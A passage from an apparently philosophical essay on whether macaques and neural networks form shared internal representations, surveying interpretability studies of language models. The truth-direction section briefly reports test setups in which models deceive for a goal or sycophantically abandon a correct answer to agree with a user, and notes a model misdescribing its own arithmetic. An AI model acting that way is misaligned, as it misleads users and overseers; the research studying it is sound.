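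This covers cases where the female is sitting beside her ally. When she is out of sight, the rival has to treat the groomer differently from other monkeys because of something that happened earlier. A learned association can explain that, but only because it has left some lasting change in the rival's brain. So Facchin disagrees with Clark and Toribio about what the macaque stores and whether that counts as a representation, but they need not disagree about whether it stores something.

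The transfer of a new response could also test whether the state is *shared*. Suppose a female supports some monkeys because they groom her, others because they are her daughters, and others because they grew up with her. Keepers install a water spout, and after one painful encounter a macaque learns to give way there to a monkey that grooms the female. If it also gives way there to her daughters and old companions, but not to unconnected monkeys of the same size, a shared state for having her support would explain this well. If it gives way only to other groomers, it may have a separate route to the response for each kind of ally. The keepers would have to keep the female away from her allies during the test, so that the macaque couldn't use their closeness to her as a cue.

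Facchin puts the burden of proof on whoever credits the macaques with representations. He appeals to Morgan's Canon, the rule that one should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one can explain it. He thinks the burden is the same for humans. Noam Chomsky, he says, had to argue in 1959 that conditioning could not explain how people learn and follow the rules of language before he could reintroduce representations into its study.

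The bee model complicates this use of the Canon. Cope and colleagues object that the Canon depends on an agreed ranking of processes from lower to higher, and that we don't know enough about the neural mechanisms to produce one. Their model is associative, since it learns by a simple rule that strengthens or weakens connections according to reward. But it associates reward with the firing of neurons that respond in the same way to every new stimulus. Showing that a macaque's avoidance was associative would therefore not show that the macaque lacked a shared state.

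Comparative researchers contrast association with cognition, and often treat cognition and representation as the same thing. Facchin infers from this usage that associative processes are non-representational. But the usage does not show that an association can never link states that represent something, and on the modest account of representation some associations plainly do.

He has a stronger case about (R) in a demanding sense, because anyone who says that the macaque's inner state can be wrong about social support needs some evidence for that. But he accepts that an opponent who says there are no representations also has a substantial burden of proof.

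With (C), neither position should be the default. The claim that a macaque has separate routes for groomers, daughters and companions is as much a claim about its brain as the claim that the routes meet. The two claims predict different behaviour at the water spout, so an experimenter can test them without assuming either.

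## Do neural networks form a shared state when trained on such properties?

Researchers can test the convergence claim (C) more directly in an artificial neural network than in a macaque because they can record every unit in the network. If they also designed the task, they know which property the right answers depend on and can look for an internal state that corresponds to it.

The units in a network's *hidden layers*, between its input and its output, work much like the sorter's forty random units, each of which passed a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. Their weights also start out random, but during training a procedure called *gradient descent* repeatedly adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error in the output, without anyone specifying what the hidden layers should contain.

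### Same or different

A standard test for networks uses sameness, the property bees learned in the Y-shaped maze. The network receives one image of two shapes and has to answer "same" or "different". If each shape is a pattern of black and white squares on a ten-by-ten grid, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, and so 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) images for which the right answer is "same". An image of two crosses and an image of two scribbles are both among them, though they have no pattern of pixels in common. Changing one square in one of the crosses barely changes the image but makes the right answer "different", so similarity between images is a poor guide to the answer.

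According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a network could learn the task if it could describe each object separately and then base its answer on the relation between the two descriptions. This comparison would also work for shapes the network had never encountered.

Early convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, seem not to have formed a shared state. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes their results on 23 visual puzzles that people can grasp from a few examples. The networks did well on the spatial puzzles and badly on the same-different ones. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) concluded from a controlled test that the networks solved same-different tasks by rote memorisation. They failed altogether when the images varied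 too much to memorise.

Nautilus reports that in 2020 Christina Funke and Judy Borowski raised accuracy above 90 per cent by using a network with fifty layers instead of six, but did not test it on images from outside the puzzle set. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) objected that most tests had this weakness. When they tested networks on images substantially different from the training images, accuracy dropped significantly. Neither a wider range of training images nor an architecture designed for visual relations solved the problem. They concluded that same-different relations were "beyond the scope of current DCNNs" (deep convolutional networks).

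Later results have superseded that conclusion. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) compared several architectures and several kinds of *pretraining* (earlier training on other material). Certain pretrained transformers (networks that learn which parts of an input to combine with which) reached nearly perfect accuracy on images unlike those in their same-different training. Convolutional networks have since partly caught up. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that they can learn the relation through meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly.

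Pretraining may help because, as Clark and Thornton argued, learners can reuse what they learned on easier problems. Success with unfamiliar shapes rules out rote memorisation, but it is weak evidence for (C) because the network has only one question to answer. The network may compare the two shapes and send the result straight to the output, in which case the only state common to all the matching pairs is the answer.

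### Training on several tasks

A network trained to answer several questions about the same objects is more informative, because a state that supports all the answers can't be identical to any one of them. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) studied what happens inside such a network as the number of questions grows.

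In their main experiments, five numbers described each object, which we can think of as its value, bulk, age and so on. The network received these numbers only after another network had scrambled them into a pattern of activity that varied in nearly 200 dimensions, with about 4 per cent of its units active for any one object. In this scrambled form, the objects were like the caps and ribbons in the crow with separate states, because a reader fitted on objects from one half of the range did much worse on the other half.

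Johnston and Fusi then trained the main network to answer a set of yes-or-no questions about each object. Each question corresponded to a random flat boundary through the space of the five numbers. For the clerk, one such question might be whether an object is valuable enough, given its bulk, to go in the safe. After training, they tested the last hidden layer for cross-condition generalisation by fitting a reader for a new question, or for the size of one of the five numbers, on half of the range and testing it on the other half.

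With one question, activity in this layer collapsed onto a single line, which corresponded to the answer. The network had discarded most other information about the objects, and readers for anything else did badly. With ten questions, the readers worked well in both halves. The table gives the number of questions that the network needed before a reader passed each test. (An *r*² of 0.8 means that the reader accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the number it was estimating.)

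| Training questions | New question: over 90% correct | Size of a number: *r*² over 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 9 |
| Far more objects on one side of the boundary | 9 | 9 |
| Each question applies to only part of the range | 14 | 14 |
| Each example comes with the answer to only one question | 11 | 14 |

In the network trained on ten questions, each of the five numbers had roughly its own direction in the layer's activity, and that direction was the same whatever the other four numbers were. This is close to (C)'s requirement that one part of the clerk's state be the same for a coin and a cheque while other parts differ.

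Johnston and Fusi explain the result with a simplified network whose outputs are weighted sums of the hidden layer's activity. For an object *x*, its error is

*L*(*x*) = ½ Σᵢ [sign(*Ax*) − *Wr*(*x*)]ᵢ²,

where each row of *A* defines one question's boundary, so that sign(*Ax*) is the list of right answers. The hidden activity is *r*(*x*), and *W* contains the weights from it to the outputs. The error is smallest when *r*(*x*) is a linear transformation of the list of answers, so training strengthens activity of that form. Ten questions have ten answers, but all ten depend on the same five numbers, so the list varies in only about five independent ways. In general, the strengthened activity has about as many dimensions as there are questions or underlying numbers, whichever is fewer. With one question, it has one.

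If this explanation is right, questions that don't follow the underlying numbers should not have the same effect. Johnston and Fusi tested this by dividing the space into boxes and assigning each box "yes" or "no" at random. A network trained only on these random questions did not recover the five numbers. But a network also trained on fifteen ordinary questions still had a strongly organised hidden layer, even with more than 45 random questions.

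So a large number of tasks is not enough. While the clerk's ten uses for a judgment of value would encourage a shared state because they all depend on value, ten arbitrary rules, such as photographing coins and promises but not banknotes, would not. Puebla and Bowers tried training their networks on the unfamiliar images with a different task. This did not help, possibly because the networks could do that task without comparing the shapes.

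Johnston and Fusi's test has one limit that matters for open-endedness. They restricted the *reader* to half of the range, but the network had trained on objects from all of it. The test therefore shows whether a network puts familiar kinds of object into a common form, but not how it would respond to a form of payment invented after its training.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves that any system that perfectly answers enough questions of this kind must contain the underlying numbers.

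In this set-up, the system receives a series of noisy observations of an object and has to give the probability that the answer to each question is yes. The proof relies on the fact that a correct probability determines how far the average of the observations is from the threshold between yes and no. Suppose the question is whether an object's value is above some threshold, and the average has a typical error of 0.1. If the correct probability of "yes" is 84 per cent, the average must be about 0.1 above the threshold; if it is 98 per cent, about 0.2 above.

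Several distances together fix the object's position. If one question reveals that value is 0.1, and another reveals that value plus bulk is 0.3, then bulk must be 0.2. In general, the best estimate of the underlying numbers after *t* observations is

*μ* = (*C*ᵀ*C*)⁻¹*C*ᵀ[(*σ*/√*t*) Φ⁻¹(*Ŷ*) + *b*].

Here *Ŷ* is the list of probabilities, and Φ⁻¹ converts each one into a number of standard deviations. The amount of noise in one observation is *σ*, and *C* and *b* give the directions and positions of the boundaries. The rest of the formula finds the position that best fits all the distances. Vafidis and his co-authors also show that if the output units use the usual S-shaped activation function, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity approximately recovers *μ*.

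The theorem needs several assumptions:

- There must be at least as many questions as underlying numbers, and their boundaries must point in enough different directions. Two parallel boundaries can't fix a position on a plane.
- The observations must contain some noise. Without it, a perfect system would give every probability as 0 or 1, and these carry no information about distance.
- The boundaries must be flat in the space of the underlying numbers, though the result extends to smooth curves that bend gently compared with the noise.
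- Apart from the noise, two different objects must never produce the same observation. This excludes a forgery that looks exactly like a genuine note.
- The probabilities must be correct. If they contain independent errors that average to zero, the estimate is still roughly right, and four times as many questions will roughly halve its error.

Vafidis and colleagues also trained networks to test the prediction. Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, developed the expected structure once there were at least as many questions as underlying numbers. They needed more questions than that before the directions for different numbers became perpendicular, but transformers did not.

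The guarantee gives (C) less support than it seems to, because the proof works backwards from the answers and places no condition on how the system reached them. The theorem would also apply to a version of the case-by-case machine with separate detectors for coins and cheques, each giving correct probabilities for every question, even though their routes meet only at the outputs. The guaranteed state therefore need not be distinct from all the responses taken together, though it is distinct from any single one. Johnston and Fusi's networks provide better evidence on this point, since they had an organised state in the last hidden layer and, to some degree, in earlier ones.

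With only one question, the formula yields one distance, which is the system's confidence in its answer. We can't infer from this whether anything else inside the system is shared.

### One picture from two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that good performance implies well-organised hidden layers. They suspect that ordinary training tends to produce what they call *fractured entangled representations*. A network is fractured if it handles one regularity through several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. A fractured network therefore resembles the case-by-case machine. They use "representation" for any pattern of hidden activity, so their hypothesis concerns (C), not the representation claim (R).

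The researchers' main comparison uses networks that each produce a single picture. The input is a point's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and the output is the colour at that point. Running the network on every point produces the whole picture. Each hidden unit also has some level of activity at every point, so the researchers can display it as a picture too.

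The picture is a skull whose left and right sides almost match. Being part of an eye socket is a small disjunctive property, because a point can have it by lying in either of two regions, one on the left and one on the right. A hidden unit treats the two sides alike if its activity is the same at mirrored points. A unit that applies a bell-shaped curve to horizontal position does this, because the curve has the same height at 3 and −3.

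People bred a picture of a skull on Picbreeder, a website where they chose the pictures they liked while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. Kumar and his co-authors then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce that skull. The two pictures look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. In the trained network, the twelve layers before the output show irregular patches, and the two sides match only in the output.

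The researchers also changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, some of these changes opened the skull's mouth or closed one eye. In the trained network, the changes distorted the picture incoherently and almost always broke its symmetry.

Kumar and his co-authors looked for a state common to both sides that might be spread over many units of the trained network, so that no single unit shows it. They re-described the activity in terms of its main directions of variation, and also altered many weights at once in random directions. They report that the trained network still looked fractured and that the bred one still changed in meaningful ways.

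The comparison shows that a network can produce the right outputs without first forming a shared state. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the more general case of networks that are equivalent on ordinary observations but differ under intervention.

The reason the two skulls differ is less clear. Gradient descent trained the network on every point of one picture, so there were no unseen points on which a shared state could have improved its performance. The bred network had grown from a smaller one, and its ancestors were symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull. People had also selected those ancestors over many generations. Kumar and colleagues do not attribute the difference to gradient descent alone, and cite earlier work in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target.

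### What follows for larger networks?

Kumar and his co-authors offer only hints about larger systems, mostly from behaviour. They asked the language model GPT-3 how many things someone has if they have three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. For three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. Separate mechanisms for adding stationery and animals would explain this, but a single mechanism could also fail if it received the words for animals in a garbled form. GPT-4 answered correctly for every category of object. The researchers acknowledge that it may have come to use one procedure for all of them, or may just have enough separate procedures to cover the cases.

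They also ask what would happen if a network learned to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, but leave the question for future work. Johnston and Fusi's results give some reason to expect more sharing as the number of skulls grows, provided that the skulls vary in a few common ways. However, a network with five underlying numbers is much simpler than one that draws skulls, let alone one that writes.

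Later experiments show gradient descent can produce more orderly hidden layers under some conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a bred network, randomised its other weights and retrained it. Some of its hidden units became symmetric. They got a similar result from an ordinary trained network by repeatedly removing units that nearly duplicated others, which reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343. The effect was strongest at a particular number of layers for each picture and weakened quickly with more or fewer layers. Other ways of removing the same number of weights did not produce it.

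In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on division modulo 97 and tested them on unseen pairs of numbers. In this arithmetic, whole numbers start again from 0 after 96. That makes 5 × 20 equal to 3, because 100 is 3 more than 97, so 3 divided by 20 is 5. There are 96 pairs of numbers whose quotient is 5, and no digit or size is common to them all. In a typical run, a transformer learned its training pairs in under 1,000 steps but got almost every unseen pair wrong for tens of thousands more. After about 79,000 steps, it got at least 99 per cent of the unseen pairs right. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

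Regular patterns had been forming gradually in the hidden units before the improvement appeared. Sheppard and colleagues sped this up by adding a second network that learned to compress the first one's hidden activity, and by rewarding the first network when its activity was easy to compress. Combined with weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, this made the transformer succeed in less than a tenth of the usual number of steps. So ordinary training can lead from memorised cases to a general method, though sometimes very slowly. As with parity, a general method need not include a single state for each answer. The network could form regular patterns across many pairs and still bring the 96 pairs together only at the output.

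Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether a fractured network learns differently. One of their tasks was to draw a V, the graph of *y* = |*x*|. A simple network can do this with one unit for positive inputs and another for negative ones. If both units feed a single multiplier *k*, the network has a shared part. If each has its own multiplier, *a* or *b*, the network has two separate routes. Suppose we train only the multipliers, using only positive inputs, until the right arm has a slope of 1.2. The left arm also becomes steeper if the multiplier is shared, but doesn't change if the multipliers are separate.

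Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on one side towards a new slope and then back to the old one, and checked the other side. Networks they had built by hand to be symmetric kept the original shape much better than networks trained from scratch. The networks trained from scratch can't have had fully separate routes for the two sides, since training on one side would then have left the other unchanged. The damage is therefore better evidence of entanglement than of fracture. They add that even a symmetric network can lose its symmetry if the new slope is too far from the old one.

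Some researchers expect transformers, at least, to develop orderly representations by default. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that a network can store predictions about independent parts of the world in perpendicular directions, which takes far fewer dimensions than storing every combination. For three parts with ten dimensions each, the combinations need 1,000 dimensions, while separate storage needs 27. The clerk made a similar saving by using thirty links instead of two hundred. But the network's saving comes from keeping independent things apart, which it could do even if it handled coins and cheques by different routes.

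*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) discusses the related idea that networks encode features as directions in their activity. It argues that researchers can test this idea only for a particular feature, and that they must specify whether they claim that the feature has formed inside the network or that later computation uses it.

(C) also needs qualifying, because it doesn't hold of all trained networks. The skull network is a counterexample, and so is any single-task network whose activity comes to reflect only its answer. Vafidis and his co-authors have proved something close to (C) for systems that meet certain conditions, but the state their proof guarantees may exist only at the outputs. Outside those conditions, (C) describes a tendency, which is strongest when many tasks depend on the same few variables. Even then, most of the evidence comes from objects within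 the range the network trained on. The pretrained transformers did handle unfamiliar images, but, as with the bees, a single method of comparison covers every case of sameness, whereas no single method covers every case of value.

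## What have researchers found inside large language models?

A large language model is trained to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in text about almost everything, rather than to recognise one chosen property. This amounts to training on a huge number of tasks, many of which depend on the same things. For example, a model that can continue a French news story, an English contract and a table of prices has to keep track of money in all three. Johnston and Fusi's results suggest that such a model would have shared states, although their networks were far simpler.

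Researchers have mostly looked for concepts simpler than value, such as being the opposite of a word or a particular country. They have also looked for the concept of truth, whose realisers are as varied as those of value and just as impossible to list.

### One concept in several languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each of the model's units has several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the units with 30 million *features*, which are rarely active and often have a recognisable meaning. They then traced which features led to the answer and drew a simplified diagram for each language. The languages only partly shared these features. Of the 27 features in the parts of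 the process they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 of the 27 had enough influence to appear in all three diagrams.

The researchers checked the diagram by changing features inside the model. They suppressed the features for opposites and switched on features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Replacing the features that track the language changed only the language of the answer.

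This resembles the divided state that a competent clerk needs. However, the edits were large. The researchers made the synonym features up to six times as active as in the prompt they came from, and the answer changed only at about four times.

To see how general the sharing was, the researchers compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, most noticeably between languages with different scripts.

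Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found much the same in four openly available models, using 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. When Llama-3, a model trained mainly on English, processed Chinese text, its activity from about layer 17 to layer 31 was closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese word. Baichuan-2, trained mainly on Chinese, showed the reverse pattern. Lindsey and colleagues take the middle position that the features are multilingual but English is the default for output.

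The sharing extends beyond translation. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the model's activity for "5+3" was more like its activity for "two plus six" than for expressions with a different value, though the two share no symbols or words. They also used the model's states for English number words to push it towards writing 2 instead of 3 in "4=1+3". At best, the model then corrected the equation to "4=1+2+1" in 90 per cent or more of 846 such sums, whereas a model that merely wrote the wrong digit would have stopped at "4=1+2". A similar edit with the English words "start" and "end" changed how a model completed a Python command in up to 67 per cent of 159 cases.

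This is good evidence that different inputs lead to a common state that later layers use, but it is weaker evidence about open-ended properties. The list of languages is fairly short, and the training text links them through dictionaries, translations and bilingual pages. It would not be surprising if a model trained on those links came to treat matching text in different languages alike.

### One state with many uses

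According to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of conscious access, the brain runs many specialised processes separately but has a small shared workspace whose contents they can all read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the direction in a layer's activity that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They could then swap two concepts by exchanging the amounts of activity along their two directions and leaving the other activity in the layer unchanged.

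One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping it for the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step like this, a swap produced the new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

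They also tested whether several processes read the same state. They made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. They tried 192 swaps across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The correct answer for the new concept became the model's first choice in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between countries worked most often and swaps between number words least often. Failures were most common where the original concept had been only weakly active, so the model may have been using some other state for those concepts.

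These trials test what happens after a state has formed, but (C) also requires that different inputs produce that state. Another experiment tests both. The researchers averaged a model's activity over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues and asked different things about it. They split this average into the part that lay along word directions, which carried about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, and the remainder. When they swapped the smaller part for that of another concept, the model gave the answer that fit the new concept on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant word directions fixed. Most of the effect therefore came from a small state that the different prompts shared.

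The model used its internal direction for a passage's language in some tasks but not others. Researchers gave it eight passages and, during the questions that followed, swapped the direction for the passage's language with that for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said that a Spanish passage was French. Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The direction for "Spanish" was about equally active in all these tasks, so a decoder would have detected it whether or not the model was using it.

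This supports the distinction between responding to a property and reasoning about it. Continuing a Spanish text in Spanish is a selective response to its being Spanish. That behavior persisted after a change to the shared state, but naming an author, which requires the model to combine the language with something else, did not. Clark's argument in *Being There* for a common inner state was about activities that involve reasoning about a property.

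The method finds only concepts with single-token names, and Gurnee and colleagues consider it an approximation. All the figures come from one company's closed models. *J-Space*, an outside write-up, reproduces a small example on an open model, which partly checks the technique but does not test the success rates.

### Stable states and working states

Language models can pick up a task from examples. After "hot → cold" and "big → small", they complete "clean →" with "dirty". Earlier researchers traced this ability to a few *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They added up these heads' outputs to get a "function vector" for the task. Many thought this vector encoded the concept of an opposite.

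Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found that function vectors change when the same task is posed as a multiple-choice question. They located other attention heads whose output, which they called a "concept vector", stayed stable across formats for verbal concepts such as *antonym*. They found no stable vector for *previous* and *next*, and linked this to models' difficulty generalising about sequences.

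The same three researchers, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, followed this up in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), which tested seven verbal relations in four models from the Llama and Qwen families. They presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. To find the heads that drive the answer, they copied activity from a normal prompt into one with scrambled examples and checked whether the right answer became more likely. To find the stable heads, they looked for outputs that were alike whenever two prompts involved the same relation. They then compared the top twenty heads on each list and found one, zero, four and one in common in the four models.

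They then added each kind of vector to Llama 3.1 70B while it read a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without an added vector, the model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent. The table shows which token's probability rose most when they added a vector for *opposite*, and by how many percentage points.

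| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector carried over the language or punctuation of its source prompts, while the concept vector carried over mainly the relation. But function vectors had a larger effect than concept vectors when the formats matched. When the researchers copied activity from prompts in one format into prompts in another, the heads that mattered were still the ones that produced the function vectors.

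Neither kind of vector clearly satisfies (C). The model uses function vectors, but they differ between formats. Concept vectors are nearly the same in every format, but the evidence that the model normally relies on them is weaker. Adding them affects the answer, but the model could still usually produce its answer without them.

Gurnee and colleagues' later results improve the case for (C) without overturning this result. Their swaps worked on concepts that a model had to infer and then use in a further step, whereas completing a list of opposites is closer to continuing a pattern. If continuing a pattern can bypass the shared state, as it did with the Spanish passages, both findings could be right. This is a conjecture, because the two groups used different models and different ways of finding the states.

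### Narrow rules and missing instances

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", although many people have thought arithmetic the clearest case for one general procedure. One unit they describe favours results between 4 and 6 and results that fit the pattern 005. This is close to a case-by-case solution, in which many rules, each covering a small range of sums, can together produce the right answer without any of them representing addition in general.

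Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in 2025 but with more structure. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku ran several routes in parallel. One worked out that the sum was near 92. Another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. (When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as pupils learn to do at school.)

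The narrow rule for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in very different contexts. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this rule with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. So in these cases the model had no single state for addition, but it did have a shared state for one small part of it. Counting rules and counting shared states can therefore give opposite impressions of the same mechanism.

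The tools used to find features create a further difficulty. Many researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to redescribe a model's activity using as few active features as possible. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) tested features for the first letter of a word. Beginning with a certain letter is a good example of a disjunctive property for a language model, because the model receives "lion" and "lamp" as separate vocabulary entries, not as strings of letters. The paper found that a feature that seems to stand for a certain first letter may fail to activate for some words that begin with that letter.

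If an autoencoder's feature for "lion" can also carry the information that the word begins with L, the autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by leaving off the general feature for words beginning with L. Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption*, and found more of it in autoencoders that were larger or allowed fewer active features. They also found general features that split into narrower ones.

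These gaps may come from the autoencoder rather than the model, since they grow and shrink with the autoencoder's settings while the model stays the same. They therefore may not show that models lack a shared state for "begins with L". The same caution applies to counts like "20 of 27", because a feature that is inactive in Chinese may reflect a real difference in the model or only how the second network divided up the model's activity. Tests that change the model's own activity and measure the effect on its output are less prone to this problem.

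### Does one direction mark truth?

"Paris is in France", "37 + 15 = 52" and "Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor" share no words, and nobody could list every true sentence. If a model has a single internal state for truth, a probe trained to detect truth in one kind of statement should also work on the others.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a weighted sum of a model's internal activity separated true statements from false ones, and often did so on other topics and sentence forms too. The weights define a *truth direction*. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had earlier tested probes built by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which use a model's internal activity to classify statements as true or false, and found that some failed on negated statements. For example, a probe that scores "Paris is in France" as true may score "Paris is not in Australia" as false.

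Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, explained part of the disagreement by testing every layer and showing that a researcher who looked at only one could have reached either conclusion, depending on the layer. They scored each reader by the chance that it would rank a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the reader almost always ranks the false statement higher. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a reader fitted on simple facts was nearly perfect on other simple facts from layer 4 onward. On negated facts, it scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered only in the middle layers, because the early direction combined truth with whether the sentence contained "not".

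The table gives some of their other results, all from layer 25 with no instructions to the model.

| Reader fitted on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with one operation | Facts about cities, including negated and joined ones | 0.96 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three | below 0.65 |
| How many of two cities are in a country | How many of five are | 0.57 |
| How many of five cities are in a country | The same kind | 0.82 |

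The top row is the most impressive because a sum and a fact about a city have little in common besides being true. The bottom two rows show that failure can occur even when the information is available. A different reader could recover the truth of statements about five cities fairly well, so the model had partly computed it but did not represent the result in the same form.

The failure on longer sums is weaker evidence, because a reader fitted on three-step sums did poorly even on three-step sums under one of the instructions, so the model may not have worked out the answers. Poulis and colleagues did not examine what the models said, and they tested only models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They also found that asking a model whether a statement was correct turned the truth directions for simple facts by almost 90 degrees, though it often improved transfer from sums to facts.

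In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied more kinds of truth in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used statements that were true by definition, observation or logic, or true in fiction or ethics. Readers fitted on any one of these five kinds worked well on the other four. They also worked on some tests from earlier research in which models deceive to reach a goal.

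Readers fitted on the five ordinary kinds of truth failed on two kinds of lying, scoring only about 0.55. For the first, the researchers asked a model a science question, then asked it again after a user who claimed to have a doctorate had stated an answer. They counted it as a lie when the model dropped its earlier answer to agree with the user. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a *true* statement went against what the user expected and counted as the lie.

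The second result, a score close to guessing, is strange because the labels were reversed. A reader that followed the truth should then score near 0, and one that followed what the user expected should score near 1. The result suggests that the instruction disturbed whatever the reader was using.

Ying and colleagues nevertheless fit one reader that did well on everything when its training included examples of everything. They take this to show that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training had failed to find it. But the connection may exist only in the reader, as it did for the imaginary crow with separate states. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones.

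Their attempt to steer a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, fits that suggestion. On 1,024 factual questions, moving the model's activity along most of the specific directions increased its preference for the right answer over a wrong one, while moving it along the general direction reduced that preference. All the effects were small, and the test put the general direction at a slight disadvantage, because the questions were all factual and that direction also had to cover agreeing with users.

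So the best evidence for a shared state is the transfer among the five ordinary kinds of truth, where the reader was fitted on only one. Ying and colleagues also showed that the amount of sharing varies. When they erased the information a reader could use for one kind of truth and fitted new readers on the others, some of the new readers still worked across several kinds and some did not. They describe a spectrum from general to specific directions, which seems a fair summary of the conflicting earlier results.

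A further worry is that true and false sentences may differ in style. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how accurately a classifier can separate them using only their words. For most of Marks and Tegmark's sets of statements, the words were almost no help. But a word-based classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another, and tested on statements that one is smaller, was right 0 per cent of the time, presumably because a pair of numbers that makes one statement true makes the other false. On the same test, a classifier using Llama-2-13B's activity was right only 7 per cent of the time, and one using Llama-2-70B's was right 55 per cent of the time. Although 55 per cent is close to chance, it is far above the word-based score, and suggests that the larger model had at least begun to separate truth from the order of the numbers.

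It is also unclear whether the directions mark *truth* or something that usually goes with it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reports training a classifier to distinguish likely from unlikely non-factual text, then testing it on true and false statements. The classifier carried over better when it used a description of how one layer transforms its input than when it used the layer's activity, so the choice of what to read matters. But because a classifier trained on likelihood also works on truth, the directions may mark how likely a statement is to be written. People write true sentences about cities more often than false ones, and a model trained to predict text would probably track that difference.

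### What would make these states representations?

Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when a state in a language model represents a property. The state must carry *information* about the property, the model must *use* that information, and the state must be able to *misrepresent* the property. The criteria are useful because researchers can investigate each with a separate experiment, and a state can meet one but not another.

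| State | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction for "Spanish", naming an author | Yes | Yes | After a swap |
| Direction for "Spanish", continuing the text | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Concept vector for *opposite* | Yes | Only when someone adds it | Not shown |
| General truth direction | Yes | Weak and in the wrong direction | Not shown |

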